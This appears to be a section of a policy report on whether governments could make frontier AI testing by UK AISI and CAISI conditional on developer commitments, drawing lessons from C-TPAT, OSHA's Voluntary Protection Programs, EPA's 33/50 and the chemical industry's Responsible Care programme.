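The usual reply is that a government could make only some of its services conditional. It could test every developer's models for dangerous capabilities regardless, and reserve its more valuable services for companies that commit to more. The government learns most from the capability tests, while developers have benefited most from long efforts to break their safeguards. Withholding those efforts is therefore a large loss to a developer and a smaller one to the government.

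The two invented companies show how this might work if the benefit and the burden of testing are each split into a basic part and an extra part, with the same totals as before.

| Developer | Basic test: benefit and burden | Extras: benefit and burden | Cost of refusing the basic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager firm | 3 and 2 | 7 and 2 | 0 |
| Holdout | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 4 |

The eager firm takes the basic test because 3 is more than 2. The extras are worth 7 − 2 = 5 to it, so it will accept a condition with a burden of up to 5 to get them, slightly less than the 6 it would have accepted if the government could credibly have refused to test it. The holdout takes the basic test because 2 + 4 is more than 3. It doesn't want the extras, so it won't accept a condition to get them. The government now tests both companies' models and gets one company to accept its condition, which no uniform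 condition with a burden of 5 could achieve.

A scheme might have three tiers. In the lowest, a developer would give testers access to its model and receive capability results and urgent warnings. In the middle tier, it would also promise to fix or explain serious findings and report incidents to the testers. In return, the testers would repeatedly try to break its safeguards. In the top tier, it would also accept an outside audit and a fixed waiting period before release, in return for help from specialists with classified knowledge and a public statement that it had met the terms. Neither government has announced such a scheme.

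Tiered access also has a weakness, which is that testers can't credibly threaten to withhold the benefits that matter most for safety, even from a company in the lowest tier. If UK AISI finds a simple way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model, it has to tell the developer immediately, whatever the developer has signed. That finding may be the most useful thing the company receives all year. It is also hard to justify leaving a model's safeguards weak because its developer refused an audit, since the public would be at risk.

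Public recognition is a better extra to withhold, because a government that declines to say a company meets its terms loses no information and leaves no flaw unfixed. The public would also learn more from a list of companies in a recognised upper tier than from knowing only that a government had tested a model. UK AISI still publishes its findings and could run such a list. CAISI would first need permission to speak publicly about the companies it works with.

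The holdout's choice depends on how much it loses by refusing. If officials treated companies in the lowest tier as uncooperative, perhaps by favouring top-tier companies in every contract, the holdout would lose 4 even if it joined that tier, so it would have little reason to take even the basic test. A government that wants to test every company's models therefore has to treat companies in the lowest tier as cooperative.

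### Published criteria and independent assessors

Publishing the terms in advance would make a tiered scheme more credible. If a rule reserves extended testing for developers that promise to repair serious flaws, an official who makes an exception for a favourite company risks a complaint from every competitor that accepted the terms. The potential embarrassment gives the official a reason to enforce the rule. Published terms would also protect developers from officials who add demands during a test, a reasonable fear after the export letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

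The most detailed proposal of this kind addresses a related problem. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that the process under Executive Order 14409 lacks outside checks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, and no public criteria exist for choosing the trusted partners.

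Liu proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would designate federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and one run by MITRE, are nonprofit institutions that work for government sponsors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would consult the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function each company performs.

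The assessors would also be useful for enforcing conditions. Someone has to judge whether a developer has repaired a flaw, and CAISI is poorly placed to do so if it worries that a harsh verdict will make it lose access to the next model. A separate institution with no stake in that access could be blunter. Its independence would be limited, though, because the centers Liu names work under contract to the Defense Department. The department has blacklisted Anthropic, which might not regard the centers as neutral. Another assessor would also delay launches, but Liu considers the delay manageable because the centers already have the contracts and facilities they need.

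Published criteria for trusted partners could reduce the government's leverage over developers. Approval of a lab's early customers is one of the few things officials can withhold without losing access to a model. They were already clearing partners in the summer of 2026, and an official could in principle move faster for a lab that had agreed to a condition. Officials could not make that bargain if the criteria depended only on what the customer does, such as running a power grid. Such criteria would be fairer to customers, who should not have to wait for security tools because their supplier is in a dispute with Washington. A government that wanted both published criteria and conditions for developers would need to include those conditions in the published rules.

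### What each body has the authority to demand

CAISI can put a condition in a voluntary contract without a statute, since the two sides can agree to almost any lawful term, but it would need a statute to punish a developer that refused to sign. If a signatory broke its promise, the center's most obvious response would be to end the agreement, but developers find that threat hard to believe. The no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 would also hinder officials who tried to turn a condition into a requirement for release under the order's testing framework.

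Other federal bodies have more power than CAISI. Agencies that buy AI systems can put evaluation or audit terms in their purchase contracts, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports, though its authority over access to hosted models is doubtful. These tools raise R rather than B. They would also have to be part of a coordinated policy, because a developer won't accept a burdensome condition from CAISI to avoid a penalty that another department may impose anyway.

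Congress could make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, and to a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing. But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had already made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete. For now, therefore, the realistic choice is between voluntary conditions and none. If Congress did pass such a law, its requirements would join state laws as part of the legal minimum, and CAISI could no longer offer testing in exchange for meeting them.

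UK AISI has even less leverage to enforce a condition. It is part of a government department, so ministers could presumably tell it to reserve some services for developers that accept certain terms. But its published memoranda are not legally binding, and Britain buys far less AI than the US government does. Britain is also not close to passing an AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want common international safeguards before a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

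### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to get that international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham calls it the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

- people keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
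- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third items on the list overlap with conditions that a testing body might set. The list doesn't include fixing flaws before release or waiting for tests to end. The proposed international standards that UK AISI is due to publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami may still include them.

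In the same announcement, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, with no stated conditions. He also opened the institute's expertise to other countries. Perhaps he thinks unconditional testing will build goodwill for the Compact, or that Britain isn't yet in a position to ask for anything in return. The government is at least making the service more valuable. The Budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement doesn't give testing's share.

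An international agreement to set the same conditions for testing could let UK AISI and CAISI each ask more of developers than either could alone. If only UK AISI required developers to fix serious flaws, a developer could drop the British tests, keep the American ones and still tell customers that a government had tested its model. It would lose only what the British tests add to the American ones. If both bodies required fixes, the developer could avoid the requirement only by giving up government testing altogether.

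The hardest part would be getting Washington to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations about the plan, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Trump's own accord leaves the American companies to police themselves. The two governments could more easily agree on a smaller step, such as a shared definition of a serious finding and a shared rule that developers must fix one or explain why they haven't. Their testing bodies already worked from common reports in 2024, and neither government would need a new law to take this step.

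## What other voluntary government programmes show about conditional benefits

Nobody knows from experience how AI developers would respond to conditions on testing. But American agencies have offered companies benefits for voluntary effort since at least 1982, and auditors and economists have studied some of the results closely. The customs agency inspects the cargo of cooperating companies less often, the workplace safety agency exempts well-run sites from routine inspections, and in the 1990s the environmental agency publicly praised companies for cutting toxic pollution. The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, is a useful contrast because in its early years it offered no government benefit and had no strong sanctions.

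| Programme | To get in | Benefit | How anyone checked | How a member lost its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TPAT (customs, since 2001) | Documents showing that the company meets security criteria | Fewer and faster inspections, by tier | Visits to the company's sites | Customs could suspend or remove it |
| Voluntary Protection Programs (workplace safety, since 1982) | An exemplary safety system | No routine inspections | Injury rates and site reviews | Regional officials decided whether it should stay |
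| 33/50 (environment, 1991–95) | A promise to take part | Publicity and certificates | Pollution figures that plants had to report by law | No penalty, and it could drop out freely |
| Responsible Care (chemical industry, since 1989) | Membership of the trade association | A better reputation, and advice | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 | The association could expel it, but had expelled nobody in the first decade |

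### Why members can look better than they are

Companies that choose to join a voluntary programme may already differ from those that don't, a problem economists call self-selection. Suppose 100 factories emit the same amount of pollution. Half are replacing old equipment and will cut their emissions by 40% whatever happens, while the others will cut theirs by 10%. If the first 50 join a programme that does nothing, its members' cuts will still be 30 percentage points larger than non-members'. Self-selection can also make a helpful programme look useless, if the factories that join are the ones that expect trouble and want protection.

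Researchers can compare members with non-members of similar size, industry and past pollution, but they can't see everything that matters, such as what the managers were already planning. A better method is to find something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on the plant being studied. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of Responsible Care by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join without directly changing how the owner runs a plant in Louisiana. The method fails if the owner makes the same improvements everywhere.

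### Fewer inspections for trusted shippers

US Customs and Border Protection started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Almost 11,000 companies now belong, and in 2023 members accounted for just over half of American imports by value. Customs gives each shipment a risk score and is more likely to inspect those with high scores. Member importers get lower scores.

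The benefits come in three tiers, like the tiered access that a government could offer AI developers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a company enters the first tier after officials investigate its background and review its documents. It reaches the second after they check its security on site, including at some of its foreign locations. The third is for companies that exceed the standard. The trade association ICPA told importers in *C-TPAT Benefits* (2015) that customs was 3.5 times less likely to select a second-tier company's shipments for a security examination, and nine times less likely to select a third-tier company's. Nobody could confirm such figures at the time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Supply Chain Security* (2017) that customs' data were too unreliable to show whether members were getting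 the promised benefits.

Many members value the programme anyway. *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,279 members. About half said that the benefits outweighed the costs, and another three in ten said that the two were equal. Only a third of those invited replied, and the survey excluded companies that had already left the programme. Some trucking firms couldn't realistically leave, because importers made membership a condition of their contracts. That condition probably also brought in firms that would not have joined for the shorter queues alone.

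Customs was much better at admitting members than at dealing with those that broke the rules. GAO's latest audit, *Supply Chain Security* (2026), found that 480 members had been involved in about 2,200 security incidents, such as drug smuggling, over five years. Customs' written guidance called for a full analysis of every incident, but staff completed 35. Customs suspended or removed at most 166 members, a count that appears to include duplicates. One airline was involved in 37 further incidents after customs declined to investigate an earlier one. Customs suspended it in October 2023 and reinstated it the following April. It was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of that September. Officials told GAO that they try to fix a member's security problems before punishing it.

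Members bring in half of all imports but were involved in only about 1% of recorded incidents. This is weak evidence that they smuggle less. Most recorded incidents involved express parcel services, which carry a very different mix of goods from container ships. Customs also inspects members' shipments less often. Suppose that one container in 1,000 holds drugs in both groups, and that inspectors open a random 9% of non-members' containers but only 1% of members'. Out of 100,000 containers from each group, they would find nine drug shipments from non-members and one from members, even though both groups smuggled equally.

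GAO also found that the programme lacked measures of its results. After almost 25 years, customs can't show whether C-TPAT makes members' cargo safer or mainly speeds up shipments for companies that were already careful.

### Safe workplaces that kept their status

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, designed its Voluntary Protection Programs for sites that already managed safety well. A site has to show committed managers, involved workers, control of hazards and proper training. In return, OSHA exempts it from routine inspections. By 2009 the programme covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to EHS Today, a trade magazine.

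A dangerous factory might improve to qualify, but nobody knows how often that happens. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (GAO, 2009) found that OSHA had not measured the programs' effect on injuries. OSHA had commissioned one study, but GAO considered it unreliable because of its flawed design and low response rates.

Between January 2003 and August 2008, workers died at 30 member sites of OSHA's programme. GAO found that the programme's files on those sites had no record of how its staff had responded, and that at one site inspectors had found seven serious violations related to a death. Senator Patty Murray pointed out that the audit also found that 12% of members had injury or illness rates above their industry's average, and that one site stayed in the programme despite three separate fatal accidents in five years. OSHA's goal was for members to have rates 50% below average. According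 to Safety News Alert, the Labor Department's inspector general found that some sites with above-average rates had remained in the programme for up to six years.

These figures show that a company could keep its exemption long after it had stopped earning it, and OSHA was less likely to notice because it no longer made routine visits. The audit did not compare the death rate at member sites with that of similar workplaces, so we can't tell from these figures whether member sites were more dangerous than others.

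### Praise for cutting pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered much less in its 33/50 programme. Participants got certificates, a mention in EPA reports and a chance to share techniques. The EPA asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, but it didn't require them to set their own targets.

The programme attracted large polluters, partly because the EPA asked them first. In March 1991 it wrote to the 600 companies with the highest releases, and it later wrote to about 7,500 others. Roughly 1,300 companies joined, about 16% of those invited, but they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 releases. Releases fell by 47% over the life of the programme, and the EPA announced that it had reached the 50% goal a year early. Cuts that companies had made in the three years before the programme began also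 counted towards the goal, which helped the programme meet it.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, doubted that the programme had caused the fall. They studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Some plants had also made their own commitments to the EPA, but after allowing for other differences, these plants did not reduce their releases more than the rest. The parent company got the publicity whichever plants took part, so a plant gained almost nothing from its own commitment. The study is therefore good evidence that a commitment with no reward or penalty attached changes little, but weaker evidence about public praise, because a company that joined for the praise might have cut pollution at any of its plants.

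Other researchers reached more favourable conclusions. Bi and Khanna (2012) included plants whose owners had never joined, and found that participating plants did cut their releases. Sam, Innes and Khanna found that participation encouraged companies to adopt a system for managing environmental quality, which reduced pollution. Public praise may have helped somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

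The threat of regulation probably helped too. Two of the studies that Vidovic and Khanna review found that plants were more likely to join if regulators had inspected or penalised them more often under clean air law, which suggests that some were trying to improve their standing with the authorities. But the effect of a general threat is hard to detect by comparing members with non-members. If all polluters expect stricter rules, they all have a reason to cut emissions, and the two groups may improve equally. A finding of no difference could mean that the programme and the threat both had no effect, or that the threat led both groups to cut emissions by similar amounts.

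### An industry that checked itself

The American chemical industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The association's roughly 180 member companies all had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress.

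King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members of the industry association polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same line of business. Members also improved more slowly in one analysis, but membership had no significant effect in another that allowed for lasting differences between companies, though few companies had joined or left during the period. The dirtier companies hadn't necessarily joined to protect their reputations, since the association imposed its codes on existing members and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards.

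After correcting for self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did not find in either version of their study that Responsible Care reduced pollution. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier version with fewer plants found no clear average effect on pollution per employee, so the size of the harm is doubtful.

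The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 sites, though serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. One likely reason is that the original codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them decide how much to pollute. A company can have a certified procedure for reducing waste without reducing much of it.

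### What carries over to AI testing

The White House accord of September 2026, with its company-drafted principles and company-hired auditors, looks much like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Experience with that programme suggests that auditors will achieve little if they only check whether a company has the right procedures. They would need to check something measurable, such as whether the company fixed each serious flaw that government testers reported.

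C-TPAT's record also gives reason to doubt that a testing body would enforce its conditions strictly. Customs loses very little by removing one of its 11,000 members, yet it rarely investigated their incidents. CAISI has more reason to forgive a broken promise, because removing a developer would mean losing early access to a frontier model. GAO recommended that customs write down its criteria for punishing members and record the reasons for each decision. CAISI could adopt both practices before it signs a conditional agreement, while it has no particular company to protect.

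Customers may be better enforcers. Importers required the trucking firms they hired to be C-TPAT members, and large banks or hospital groups could similarly refuse to buy models that no government had tested. That would pressure developers that refuse testing and would need no new law, though buyers would still have to ask what the testers found.

### Few companies and short product cycles

The statistical methods in these studies need hundreds or thousands of companies or plants, but there are only about six large American AI developers, most of which have already signed with CAISI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins at about the same time, researchers can hardly identify a programme's effect. Evaluations of AI testing will therefore rely more on individual cases. Testers could also run small experiments, for example by choosing at random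 which of a developer's safeguards to attack first and later comparing how well each one resists a new team.

Enforcement can be easier when there are few companies, though. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a safety body run by the American nuclear industry, which one earlier study judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, its members competed less with one another, and it had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely. The American government has put heavy pressure on them, but no regulator is responsible for acting on CAISI's findings.

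AI also changes much faster than ports or factories. Customs first updated its security criteria for C-TPAT members in 2020, 19 years after it wrote them. Under the statute, a member that loses its benefits has 90 days to appeal, and the government has another 180 days to decide. By then, a frontier developer might have replaced the model in dispute. A safety status that lasts for years would be of little use, because a company's next model can have quite different abilities. Any condition on AI testing would have to apply to each major model, with decisions in days or weeks.

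### When the reward is an inspection

The biggest difference is that Customs and OSHA reward good behaviour with fewer inspections, while UK AISI and CAISI would reward it with more.

When US customs removes a careless importer from C-TPAT, its voluntary supply-chain security programme, it inspects more of that company's containers, so the punishment also protects the public. Withdrawing pre-deployment testing from an AI developer would leave the public less protected, so a threat to do so is hard to believe.

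The same difference makes it less dangerous to admit a bad company. A smuggler that gets into C-TPAT faces fewer searches, and a dangerous factory in OSHA's programme avoids routine visits, but a careless AI developer that signs a testing agreement lets experts examine its models. A testing body should therefore make basic membership easy, as the EPA did when it approached the largest polluters first and asked them for very little. A high entry standard like OSHA's would keep out the developers that most need testing.

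A government could copy C-TPAT more closely by offering developers relief from some other burden. Companies value exemptions from customs and OSHA checks because customs can search any company's containers and OSHA can inspect workplaces that never volunteered. But the AI testing bodies have no such right, so lawmakers would first have to create a duty, such as a compulsory audit, and then lighten it for developers with a good testing record. OSHA's experience suggests that this relief should expire automatically unless the developer earns it again with its next model.
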